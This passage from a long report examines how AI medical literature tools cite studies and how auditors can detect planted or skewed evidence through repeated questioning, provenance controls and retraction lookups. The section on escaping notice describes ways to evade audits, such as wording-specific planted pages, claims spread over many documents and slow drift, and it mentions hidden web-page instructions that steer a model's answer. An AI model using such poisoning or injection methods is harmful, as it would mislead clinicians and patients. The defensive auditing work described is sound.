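Luna was still right on 93.5% of the direct questions it answered, so snippets are often enough. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical lists of ten results, always including the correct page. The share of searches in which a model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share fell to 9.9%, which suggests that how often a model opens no page depends on the search tool as well as the model.

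Across the seven set-ups, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. This doesn't prove that opening the page prevents errors, because the models chose when to open one and may have done so for different kinds of question. In a smaller but more convincing test, one model accepted an outdated claim about an athlete's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page in the list, and in none when the page was already in its prompt. For another model, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

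A third, weaker model still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims when the correct page was in its prompt. Walters and colleagues examined failures of this kind inside the model and found that the new club ranked above the old one at an intermediate stage of processing, but the old one overtook it just before the answer. Here the model kept to a mistaken memory despite good evidence, the opposite of the other experiments, in which GPT-4.1 abandoned correct knowledge for a false document. A general instruction to trust sources less could reduce GPT-4.1's kind of error but increase this one.

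The results may not carry over well to medicine, because sports questions produced the worst error rates. For the drug-label questions, the snippets contained the current wording only 8% of the time and never contained the outdated wording, so a model answering from them would usually have had to guess or rely on memory.

Walters and colleagues, who did not plant any false material, warn that models may repeat misleading text from a snippet without opening the page. An attacker who exploited this would not need to write a convincing trial report, because the model would see only a sentence or two of it.

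## What repeated questioning can reveal about skew

When Qi and Pan repeated their question about lung cancer trials, some trials appeared in every run while others appeared only in some. Anyone could run this test, because it requires only a list of the eligible studies and asking the same question many times. It can show that a system cites some eligible studies more often than others. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker is promoting those studies, because systems that nobody is known to have attacked produce the same pattern.

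### Twenty runs of the ten-trial example

In the earlier example, a drug helped in five of ten similar trials. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about the drug 20 times, in a new conversation each time, and every answer cites five of the ten trials. A chatbot that picked at random would include each trial in about half of the runs. Suppose the auditor gets these counts instead:

| Result of the trials | Runs in which each trial appeared (of 20) | Average inclusion frequency |
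|---|---|---|
| Drug helped | 20, 19, 17, 16, 13 | 85% |
| Drug did not help | 7, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 15% |

These counts are only estimates of the true inclusion frequencies, since another 20 runs would give somewhat different ones. A trial with a true frequency of *p* appears in all 20 runs with probability *p*^20, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the trial seen 20 times has a true frequency of at least 86%. By the same reasoning, the trial that never appeared has a true frequency of at most 14%. The estimate for the trial seen seven times is less precise, with a two-sided 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 18% to 57%.

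With fewer runs, the uncertainty is much greater. A trial that appears in three out of three runs could have a true frequency as low as 37%, and for five out of five it could be as low as 55%. In Qi and Pan's test of ChatGPT, KEYNOTE-024 appeared in all five runs and KEYNOTE-042 in two. The two trials therefore differed in only three runs, and all three differences would favor the same trial by chance one time in four, so the gap between 100% and 40% could easily be luck.

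Companies that track how often chatbots cite a website face the same problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines "citation prevalence" as the share of responses that cite a given site, which is inclusion frequency applied to websites. Sielinski, who works for the AI-visibility company IQRush, argues that nobody should report such figures without a margin of error. In an example about running gear, one site received 9.5% of the citations and another 6.0%, but their 95% intervals overlapped, at roughly 5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%.

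The auditor mainly wants to know whether a trial's inclusion is related to its result. A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would give the five favourable trials the five highest inclusion frequencies. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten trials. If a trial's result had no bearing on its selection, each set of five would be equally likely to rank highest, so the probability is 1/252, or about 0.4%. It doubles to 0.8% if the auditor would have been just as suspicious of five unfavourable trials at the top.

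However, if one of the top five trials had been unfavourable, the evidence would be weak. The auditor would have to count all 26 splits with at least four favourable trials in the top five, which gives a probability of about 10%.

Asking more often does not solve this. Extra runs measure more precisely how often each trial appears, but they don't add trials, so the probability can never fall below 1/252. With three favourable and three unfavourable trials, the minimum is 1/20. The test is therefore weakest on questions about rare diseases and new drugs, where a planted paper would have the least competition. It also assumes that nothing else links the selection of the trials. If one research group ran all five favourable trials and published them in the same journal, a chatbot might include or omit them together for that reason.

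### How much answers vary without an attack

Identical questions get different answers mainly because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. Switching off this randomness does not always make the output repeatable. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how calculations are rounded, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. If the changed word is part of a search query, the search may return different documents. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents which search and write long reports can produce substantially different findings and citations when given the same request again.

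Changes on the web could also explain the variation. To reduce that possibility, Sielinski submitted the same queries to three AI search services at ten-minute intervals and checked whether the cited pages had changed. Most had not, so most of the variation came from the services themselves.

The closest published match to the 20-run example is *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, in which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 80 general questions to ChatGPT's web search 20 times each with both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. They recorded which pages each run retrieved and which it cited. Of the pages retrieved for a question, 41% with GPT-5.3 and 45% with GPT-5.5 appeared in a single run. Only 9% and 8%, respectively, appeared in 14 or more runs.

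When an ordinary search is repeated, a few pages therefore keep appearing while many others come and go. An auditor who treated this pattern as a sign of manipulation would find manipulation almost everywhere.

Part of the reason is that ChatGPT wrote its own search query instead of using the user's exact words in every run where Jiang and colleagues could see the query. Pages that recurred across runs were also somewhat more likely to be cited. When a cited page was compared with an uncited one, the cited page had recurred more often in the other runs about 62% of the time with GPT-5.3 and 65% with GPT-5.5, compared with 50% expected by chance.

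They measured the overlap between two runs with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both runs. It averaged about 0.30 for exact pages but 0.40 or more for websites, because repeated runs often found different pages on the same site. For medical evidence, an auditor should count trials rather than web addresses. One trial may have a journal article, a PubMed record and several press releases, so a chatbot can cite a different page each time and still be citing the same trial.

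Long research reports can vary far more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 different web addresses, but two reports typically shared only one or two of them (a median overlap of just over 0.01). The names of organisations, products and techniques overlapped more, at about 0.12, and the most stable names belonged to small, well-known categories such as hacking gangs. The eligible trials of a drug are also a small, fixed set, so they would probably recur more than the sources for an open-ended question about cybersecurity.

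Even a single tool's consistency varies from query to query. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) repeated about ten queries to a literature tool and compared the reference lists. Only 13 of the 38 original references came back for one query, compared with 21 of 22 for another. A source that appears in 90% of runs might therefore be unusual for one question and routine for another, so an auditor needs a baseline from the same tool and question.

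### The librarians' study

The most direct evidence on medical literature searches comes from librarians who stood in for different users. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) had four to seven librarians send each of six tools the same two requests. One was for articles on teach-back, in which patients explain their discharge instructions in their own words, and the other was for articles on low-bacteria diets and their relation to sepsis or length of hospital stay. The librarians then asked for more articles two or three times. The study came out in October 2026, but the answers date from August and September 2024, so the scores describe versions that developers have since replaced.

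Each tool received a consistency score:

consistency = *V* / (*A* × *N*) × 100.

Here *A* is the number of different real articles that the tool produced, *N* is the number of librarians, and *V* is the total number of times librarians saw those articles, counting each article at most once per librarian. On the question about diets, OpenEvidence gave the same six articles to all five librarians, so *V* was 30 and the score was 30 / (6 × 5) × 100 = 100. The score is the average inclusion frequency of the real articles that the tool produced at least once, counting each librarian's whole conversation as one run.

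The table combines both requests. The last column gives the share of each tool's citations for which the librarians could find no matching source.

| Tool | Consistency score | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 87 | 0% |
| Perplexity | 63 | 3% |
| Claude | 50 | 27% |
| Copilot | 32 | 42% |
| Gemini | 24 | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 21 | 71% |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the lowest possible score depends on the number of users. Every article in the calculation had at least one viewer, so *V* is at least as large as *A* and the score cannot fall below 100/*N*. Four librarians sent the teach-back request to Claude, six to ChatGPT and seven to Copilot, so the minimums are 25, about 17 and about 14. This difference probably accounts for some of Claude's lead. ChatGPT's overall score of 21 is close to its minimum, so most of the real articles it offered must have reached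 only one person. Ettien and colleagues describe the score as a rough value.

The tool that invented no citations was the most consistent, and consistency fell among the others as invented citations rose. The formula does not force this result, because it excludes invented citations. A likelier explanation is that tools that search a collection tend to find the same articles, while a model answering from memory reconstructs its references each time. According to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), such a model assembles a citation from names, titles and journals that often occur together in its training text. The librarians rarely saw the same invented citation twice, so a reference that recurs in separate conversations is more likely to exist. Recurrence does not rule out a planted paper, because planted papers also exist.

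A high score also doesn't show that the cited articles are balanced. If the six articles on diets had all taken one side, every librarian would have received the same one-sided list and the score would still have been 100. Ettien and colleagues did not compare the articles with a reference set or assess their quality, so their study measures consistency but not skew. Consistency can even make skew harder to notice, because doctors who get different lists from ChatGPT may notice and look further, which they would have no reason to do if OpenEvidence gave them the same list.

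In the ten-trial example, a perfectly consistent tool would give each trial a frequency of 0% or 100%, so the auditor would learn as much from the first run as from all 20. The permutation test would still apply, because it compares trials with one another and does not rely on variation between runs.

### Why good studies recur

A trial that appears in every answer may simply be highly relevant. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which concerns a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. They took four systematic reviews containing 59 clinical studies and asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number of studies on the same topics. The two lists shared 25 studies, and experts who did not know where each study came from rated 24 of those highly relevant.

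ChatGPT-5 also missed 34 studies from the reviews, and the experts considered 18 of these relevant. A sound trial can therefore be missing even if no one suppressed it. Di Febo and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they don't know whether a second attempt would have found the missing studies.

A trial may also recur because it is famous. In the same study, the articles that ChatGPT-5 found had a median of 130 citations, compared with 31 for those found through PubMed. This preference may come partly from a model's search tools. Genovese, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Decisions*, note that Google Scholar's ranking depends most on citation counts. They also had an older Gemini model answer 30 questions about burns, once from 30 highly cited papers and once from 30 papers with few citations. Average accuracy was 4.6 out of 5 with the first set and 4.2 with the second,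 a difference that could be due to chance. So a model may keep citing a trial because it is famous, even if fame is not a good reason to prefer it.

Some chatbots favour newer papers than others. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, asked four chatbots for ten articles on each of three subjects: the toxicity of aflatoxins (poisons produced by mould), hospital sanitisation and vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). They repeated each request three times in March 2026. The real articles from ChatGPT had a median publication year of 2020 and about 74 citations, compared with 2022 and 32 citations for Grok. In one run on HPV vaccination, Grok returned only papers from 2026. A landmark trial from 2010 might therefore appear repeatedly in ChatGPT's answers and seldom in Grok's, even if nobody had interfered with either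 chatbot.

De Caro and colleagues did not report how many articles recurred between runs, but found that the quality of references could change abruptly. On HPV vaccination, ChatGPT gave 12 completely accurate references across the first two runs combined and only one in the third. Stopping after two runs would have given a much better impression of its accuracy.

A model can also cite the same source repeatedly on a single subject. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT to outline the treatment of open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. ChatGPT divided the subject into 15 topics, and they requested three PubMed references for each. The 45 references came from only 36 sources, and one review article appeared under eight of the topics.

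There is no sign of an attack here. The article was a general review of open fractures, so it suited many of the topics, and the request for exactly three references per topic may have encouraged the model to reuse it. Kutluay and Kondil suggest that the model falls back on a source it can reproduce correctly when it has few others to give. The same review made up eight of the 11 completely accurate references, so counting every mention made the model look more reliable than it was. An auditor who counted every mention would similarly exaggerate a study's prominence, so inclusion frequency counts each study at most once per run.

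An auditor should compare trials that are alike in size, date and quality, for example by pairing each favourable trial with a similar unfavourable one and seeing which the model cites more often. If a trial's result made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss. With five pairs, the favourable trial would come out ahead in all of them with probability (½)^5, or about 3%, compared with 0.4% for the unpaired test. Pairing removes explanations such as size and date, but it makes the test statistically weaker, and few real questions have five close pairs.

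Whether to match trials on citation counts as well depends on the purpose of the audit. A favourable trial may attract more citations because it was favourable, and matching on citation counts removes that part of the skew from the comparison. This is reasonable when looking for outside interference, because the trial's fame is an innocent explanation. It is less suitable when checking whether readers get a fair picture of the evidence, since a favourable trial that displaces an equally good unfavourable one misleads them whatever the cause.

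### Changes over time

A sudden change in how often a trial appears is stronger evidence that something has happened. An old trial's size, quality and publication date stay the same from month to month, so they cannot explain a sudden rise. Suppose a favourable trial appeared in four of 20 runs in March and 16 of 20 in April. If its true frequency had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 2,800 comparisons (Fisher's exact test). Even if the auditor was following all ten trials, the probability that any of them would show such a gap by chance is under 0.4%.

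Repeated questioning rules out luck but not the other causes of change, which are common. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about US home internet services every day for 90 days. Within a two-week period, 63% to 67% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website was repeatable. The share of variation in common with a period two weeks later was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. With a period ten weeks later, it was 14% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and zero for Perplexity.

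Citations thus changed steadily over one summer. Chen and Koudas name one model for each service, so a switch to a new model is an unlikely explanation. They found that ChatGPT cited only pages its own search had retrieved, and that it wrote new search queries for each answer. The medical literature probably changes more slowly than web pages about broadband, but nobody seems to have measured how citations of clinical trials drift over time. Without that baseline, an auditor cannot tell how unusual a jump from four runs to 16 would be.

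A software update is another possible cause, and users may not know about it. A service can also change models partway through a test. Two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions switched to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs. They advise checking which model produced each answer. If the service doesn't display this, the auditor can at least spread the runs over several sessions and days.

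Comparisons can narrow down why a trial is cited more often. If the favourable trial goes from being cited in four runs to 16 while its unfavourable partner goes from five to 15, the system has probably started citing more trials of this kind. If the partner stays at five, the cause is more specific to the favourable trial. The auditor can also repeat questions about unrelated drugs, since an update would probably change some of those answers too. A similar rise in chatbots from several developers would point to a change in the published material, because the developers are unlikely to have made the same update at the same time.

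A change in the published material can still be innocent. For example, a new guideline may have recommended the drug and cited the trial. The auditor can check by opening the pages that the chatbot now links to. If a guideline accounts for the rise, there is nothing to pursue. If the links lead to a dozen recent articles on websites owned by clinics that sell the drug, the auditor has reason to investigate further. Even then, someone would have to show that those pages caused the rise and that their owners intended it. Promptwatch's measurements of Reddit citations had the same limitation.

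A before-and-after test works only if someone asked the question before the change. A hospital that routinely monitors its tools would have earlier runs to compare, but a patient who becomes suspicious of an answer would not. The test also misses any campaign that was already under way at the first measurement.

### No test yet against planted material

No one appears to have published a test of whether asking one question repeatedly would expose documents planted by researchers, so we don't know how often the method would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

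In the closest experiment, *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) built a program that runs thousands of varied queries against a collection and counts how often each item reaches the top results. An item that appears for an unusually large number of unrelated queries is called a hub. Some hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can also create one so that a single planted item reaches many users.

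The researchers planted ten hubs in two collections of about 5,000 images, and nine of the ten items with the most suspicious scores were planted. In tests on PubMed abstracts, the basic recurrence score separated planted items from genuine ones perfectly as long as no more than 2% of the collection was planted. It performed worse at larger shares because the planted items then changed what looked normal.

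These results are better than an outside auditor could expect. The program needs direct access to the collection, which a clinical tool's operator has but its users do not. The planted items were also vectors the researchers had optimised directly. An attacker who has to write a readable abstract would probably produce a less extreme hub, which would reach fewer users but also be harder to detect.

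In a test more relevant to medical questions, Habler and colleagues planted ten malicious hubs that each dominated a single topic, and 15 harmless hubs that appeared for queries of every kind. In a scan across all topics, the harmless hubs recurred most and filled the list for review, so the program flagged none of the malicious ones. It found all ten when the researchers limited the queries to the topic under attack, but this requires already knowing which topic that is. A false paper about one drug would appear for an even narrower range of queries.

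### How an attacker could escape notice

An attacker could use material that surfaces only for certain wordings, much as the invented eye disease came up in one conversation only after a mention of screens. Suppose a planted page appears for 5% of the ways in which people phrase a question. An auditor who picks one wording and repeats it 20 times has a 95% chance of never seeing the page. With 20 different wordings, the chance of missing it falls to

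0.95^20 ≈ 36%,

and it takes 59 wordings to bring it below 5%. The best plan may be to try many wordings once and then repeat those that give odd results.

Few studies have examined how much a question's wording affects which medical evidence is retrieved. Di Febo and colleagues tried four phrasings of each question and found no significant difference in the share of relevant articles, but equally relevant lists can contain different trials. *Does Agentic Deep Search Converge?* (2026), a conference session held in June, compared repeated and reworded literature searches in two AI tools, but its public description gives no results.

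Spreading the message over many documents would also work. Suppose an attacker publishes ten pages making the same claim and each appears in 8% of answers. No single page looks prominent, and an auditor would have about a one in five chance of never seeing a given page in 20 runs. But if the pages surface independently, at least one appears in 57% of answers. The 40 X-rays that Yang and colleagues planted worked on the same principle. To detect this, an auditor has to group the sources by claim or publisher as well as count each one.

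A patient attacker might settle for a modest effect. If the number of runs citing a trial rose from four in 20 to eight, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time, so the auditor couldn't conclude that anything had changed. To detect a true rise from 20% to 40% four times out of five, the auditor would need roughly 80 runs before the change and 80 after it. A rise spread over several months would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary drift.

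Repeated questioning is more useful against a fabricated study than against one-sided promotion of real ones. A fabricated study will not be in the reference set, so the auditor can look up every unfamiliar title. Asking the question 20 times gives at least a 95% chance of seeing any study that appears in at least 14% of answers. One appearance is enough to start an investigation, so the auditor doesn't need to prove that a fake recurs too often.

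Some attacks would leave the inclusion frequencies unchanged. An attacker could hide an instruction on a web page telling a model to describe the drug as effective while still citing the same ten trials. Only someone who compared the answer with the trials themselves would find the error.

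## Keeping poisoned sources out of clinical collections

The operator of a retrieval tool chooses which documents it can search and can refuse a bad one before anyone asks a question, while an outside auditor can see only what the tool cites. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes the usual fixed collection as one where the operator knows the sources in advance and few people can add or change documents. Both features make it harder to plant a document there than on the open web.

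### Admission, versions and provenance

Operators admit documents in two main ways. Some license a journal and import everything it publishes, which leaves the decision to the journal's editors. Others have experts read the research and write summaries, and let the model search only those summaries. UpToDate, a reference work owned by Wolters Kluwer, takes the second approach. According to the company's account, reported by the Chinese news site 鲁网 (2026) in *威科UpToDate Expert AI亮相第20届中国医院院长年会*, some 7,600 clinical experts screen, appraise and grade studies before anything enters the collection. A fraudulent paper would have to get past both a journal and an UpToDate author, but the second review also delays sound new papers.

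Once a document is in, the operator needs to know which version the model used and who approved it. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system for this. Named people hold the role of editor or reviewer for each part of the collection, and the model can use only published versions. Each version *i* also gets a hash, a short code computed from its text, author, date and number and from the previous version's hash:

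*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, textᵢ, authorᵢ, dateᵢ, *i*).

If someone edits an old version, its hash and every later hash change. Staff can detect this by comparing the latest hash with a copy stored out of the intruder's reach. The copy has to be kept there because someone with full control of the system could recompute the whole chain.

Hashes detect tampering but don't prevent it, and they don't verify that a source's content is true. If a reviewer approves a fabricated trial, it still gets a valid record.

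Version records also help when an outdated guideline is stored beside its replacement, an ordinary problem in medicine. Sulpovar and colleagues tested a model on 30 questions with outdated documents in the collection. It gave acceptable answers 97% of the time when it could use only approved current versions, and 90% to 93% of the time with keyword search, a difference of one or two answers.

For a journal article, the operator can get the file directly from the publisher and check its title, authors and journal against the registry that issued its identifier. This exposes a forgery that claims to come from a real journal, but not a fraudulent article that the journal accepted.

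### What the makers disclose

OpenEvidence has announced agreements with many publishers. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) describes a deal covering Springer Nature's journals from August 2026 and mentions similar deals with NEJM Group, Wiley, the JAMA Network and several specialist societies. OpenEvidence receives everything NEJM Group has published since 1990 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four related publications. *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians* describes a deal that adds the Cochrane reviews and more than 400 journals and books. In November, ACP and OpenEvidence (2026) announced a licence for the American College of Physicians' guidance and its journal, *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

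These announcements don't list everything the tool searches. Librarians at Quinnipiac University noted that the company had announced partnerships with NEJM and JAMA, and had said in interviews that it searched 35 million peer-reviewed publications as of February 2025. They could not tell whether the tool had the full text of these papers or only their abstracts. They also could not tell whether the collection contained retracted papers or papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research.

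The collection holds 35 million papers, which is more than two publishers could have supplied and close to the size of PubMed, so it probably includes much of what PubMed indexes. If so, an attacker may only need to publish in a journal that PubMed accepts, which is much easier than publishing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The US NIH states that not all PubMed journals are peer reviewed and that PubMed is piloting the inclusion of preprints. PubMed labels preprints, so an operator can easily exclude them.

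Some of the people best qualified to examine the collection cannot access it. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who was locked out because she lacked the identification number that US clinicians have, and so could not assess the tool's sources or search precision.

OpenEvidence partly explains its individual citations. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes labels for sources that are highly relevant, come from a top journal or appeared within the past year. A proprietary algorithm determines which sources are highly relevant. A doctor cannot learn from the labels why a sixth or seventh trial is missing.

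Competitors make similar statements. According to *Elsevier makes new Ask AI Feature in ClinicalKey available* (2026), Ask AI answers only from Elsevier's ClinicalKey collection, which includes more than 900 full-text journals, and not from the open web. Abridge (2026), whose software works with doctor-patient conversations, has licensed the NEJM and JAMA journals. Doximity and Wolters Kluwer (2026) have arranged to show doctors an UpToDate-based answer beside the one from Doximity's own AI. A doctor who reads both answers could notice a bad source that had entered only one of the two collections.

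Elfie's *Evidence Sources & Methodology* is unusual in stating which sources a vendor excludes. The health technology company leaves out marketing material, preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and blog posts and opinion pieces without graded evidence.

### Bad papers in good journals

Restricting a collection to respected journals does not keep out every false paper. In a study described below, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested AI tools with 15 retracted articles. One was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which started the scare about vaccines and autism. Another was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2013, then retracted and replaced with a corrected analysis. A tool that imports everything from that journal since 1990 will include the original, so it has to mark it as retracted.

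*Beyond retractions* reports that retraction can take years, and that a paper's citations then fall by only 6.9% a year, which means they take almost ten years to halve. Half or more of the later citations still accept the original claims. Removing a retracted paper from a collection therefore leaves behind other papers that repeat its claims, as the *Cureus* article repeated the invented eye disease.

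Systematic reviews can also contain doubtful studies. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* searched Cochrane reviews for work by authors with several retracted papers. In orthopaedics, nine reviews included 11 such studies in their meta-analyses. An author's other retractions don't prove that a particular study is false, but a reference set copied from a review may still need checking. Otherwise, an auditor could count a fabricated trial as one the model should cite.

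Most retractions have nothing to do with attacks on AI. *Retractions in Rheumatology* cites estimates that misconduct accounts for 22% to 89% of retractions, depending on the specialty. Papers retracted for honest mistakes can also mislead a model, so operators have to remove them as promptly as fraudulent ones.

An operator could hold back each new paper for a few weeks to give other researchers time to find its faults. This would have done little to keep out the *Cureus* article, which stood for sixteen months, and it would delay every sound paper.

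### What a fixed list leaves out

A restricted collection also excludes good evidence. Elfie omits any guideline it has no licence for, "regardless of its clinical value". Professors told Quinnipiac University's librarians anecdotally that OpenEvidence missed some newer articles and drugs. UpToDate prints the date of the last literature search on each entry, so readers can at least judge how much the entry might be missing.

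Licensing can produce selection skew without anyone intending it. In the earlier example of ten equally good trials, suppose three of the five unfavourable ones appeared in journals whose publisher has no licensing agreement. The tool can then find five favourable trials and only two unfavourable ones, and no check on provenance would reveal the skew.

Whoever keeps the list therefore has considerable power over what doctors read, and may have other interests. OpenEvidence is free to US clinicians and makes its money from advertising. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) puts its expected advertising revenue for the year at $400 million to $500 million. OpenEvidence's advertising policy allows native advertisements, which resemble the material around them, and makes advertisers responsible for their accuracy. The company can change the policy at any time.

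There is no evidence that advertisers influence which studies OpenEvidence retrieves, and Avvenire says nobody claims that advertising determines the treatments. But in a Wolters Kluwer survey that 鲁网 describes, 72% of doctors were concerned that advertiser-driven bias might affect clinical decisions. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate by subscription, so it benefits from that concern.

Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and high-impact. A preference for famous journals makes planted papers in obscure journals less likely to appear, along with sound trials published there.

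OpenEvidence now also grades the evidence it cites. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that automates the GRADE scheme, so that a small observational study no longer looks as strong as a blinded randomised trial. This should reduce the influence of weak papers, but it may do little against fabricated ones, since a forger can describe a large blinded trial as easily as a small study. GRADE is also meant to rate a whole body of evidence, so if the tool graded only the five favourable trials, their agreement would make the evidence look more certain than it is.

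### Asking a chatbot which papers are retracted

An operator or a careful reader might ask a language model to pick out the retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of this by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave each of 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. One hundred were by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. These were his 50 most cited retracted papers and his 50 most cited unretracted ones. The other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

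On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The difference suggests they judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem in a real collection, where retracted papers are rare. Suppose that one paper in 1,000 is retracted, and that a chatbot finds half of these and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. The share of flagged papers that are really retracted is

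(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.045) ≈ 1.1%.

In a collection of 100,000 papers, staff would have to check about 4,500 flags to find 50 retractions, and would miss another 50.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. Metze and colleagues queried seven of them again three months later, using both the original prompt and a shorter one, and the same prompt produced different answers. Some of the new answers were hedged, with phrases such as "worth double-checking". The developers may have updated the models in the meantime, so the change may not be entirely due to randomness. Whatever the cause, someone checking references may get a different verdict on the same paper depending on when they ask.

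Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested more realistic uses. For each of 15 retracted articles, they asked nine free tools for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They made every request twice, between June and September 2025.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
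|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The last three tools are made for research, yet none handled a single article correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases and do not regularly update them from PubMed. If so, the fault is in the collection, and a better model would not fix it. They tested OpenEvidence separately, on the articles within its field, and it did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles.

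The figures for overviews probably overstate the tools' accuracy, since a tool also scored as correct if it failed to find the article. All of these products have changed since 2025, and current models may do better, particularly if they look up the answer.

A model's output may omit retractions of a paper or concerns about it unless someone asks. Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess each of 217 articles 30 times. All the articles had been retracted or publicly questioned by other researchers, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned this. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a follow-up in which ChatGPT judged 61 claims from retracted articles and endorsed them two thirds of the time. Some of those claims may be true, because a paper can be retracted for plagiarism or for a fault elsewhere in it.

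### Why a lookup works better

A paper's original text doesn't show that a journal later retracted it. Unless the retraction notice was in a model's training data or the model retrieves it, the model can only guess from the author's name or the paper's claims. A database lookup using the paper's identifier returns its recorded status. The result stays the same until the record changes, and a computer can check the entire collection every night.

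Retraction data are freely available. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers automatically check references against PubMed's retraction notices or Crossref, which registers article identifiers and distributes the Retraction Watch Database.

Retraction lookups can miss unreliable papers. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* notes that the Retraction Watch Database cannot cover every retraction. *Beyond retractions* reports that journals are inconsistent in issuing expressions of concern, the warnings that sometimes precede a retraction. A collection may also hold the same study as a preprint, a journal article and an archived copy. The operator has to link these copies, or the tool may keep citing the preprint or archived copy after the journal has withdrawn the article.

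The tool then has to show the result to the reader. In *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre reports searching for a retracted article in three research tools. Consensus gave no warning, but linked to the publisher's page, which had one. SciSpace did not find the retraction notice.

The most serious limit is that a lookup cannot find a false paper before someone exposes it. Nightly checks would have removed the *Cureus* article within a day after its retraction, but not before it.

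### What a hospital could do routinely

A hospital can prepare for such cases by logging the evidence pool for every answer. Each entry would hold the question, the date, the model's version, any search queries the model wrote, the identifier and version of each passage it received, and which passages it cited. If a journal later retracts a paper, staff can search the log for answers that drew on it and tell the clinicians who asked.

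Repeating a query later may retrieve different documents, so only a record made at the time can show what the model received. Sulpovar and colleagues repeated 50 identical queries on an unchanged collection of 1,060 documents. With vector search in a typical configuration, the retrieved documents varied for 80% of the queries. The average overlap between repeats was 0.61 on the Jaccard scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest was 0.21.

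TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average active user of OpenEvidence asked 39.5 questions in June 2026. At that rate, 500 clinicians would produce almost 20,000 answers a month, too many for anyone to read. For routine monitoring, a hospital could instead keep a fixed panel of perhaps 30 questions, each with a reference set drawn from a recent systematic review. The panel should include some questions on new drugs and rare diseases, where a planted paper has the least competition, and a few on which a well-known study has been retracted, to test whether the tool's lookups work.

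Staff would run the panel several times, in different wordings, after every update to the model, the search software or the collection. Running it on a regular schedule is useful too, because a vendor may not announce every update. Staff would also have to add new trials to the reference sets, or the tool would look worse each year for citing them.

The log lets staff trace the cause of a change, which an outside auditor could only guess at. In the earlier example, a favourable trial went from appearing in four of 20 runs to 16. If the evidence pools are much the same as before, the model has probably changed how it chooses documents from them. If the pools have changed but the collection has not, the cause is probably the retriever or the queries. If newly admitted documents now fill the pools, staff can look up who published and approved them, and remove them while they investigate. How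 large a change should prompt an investigation depends on the statistics discussed in the previous section.

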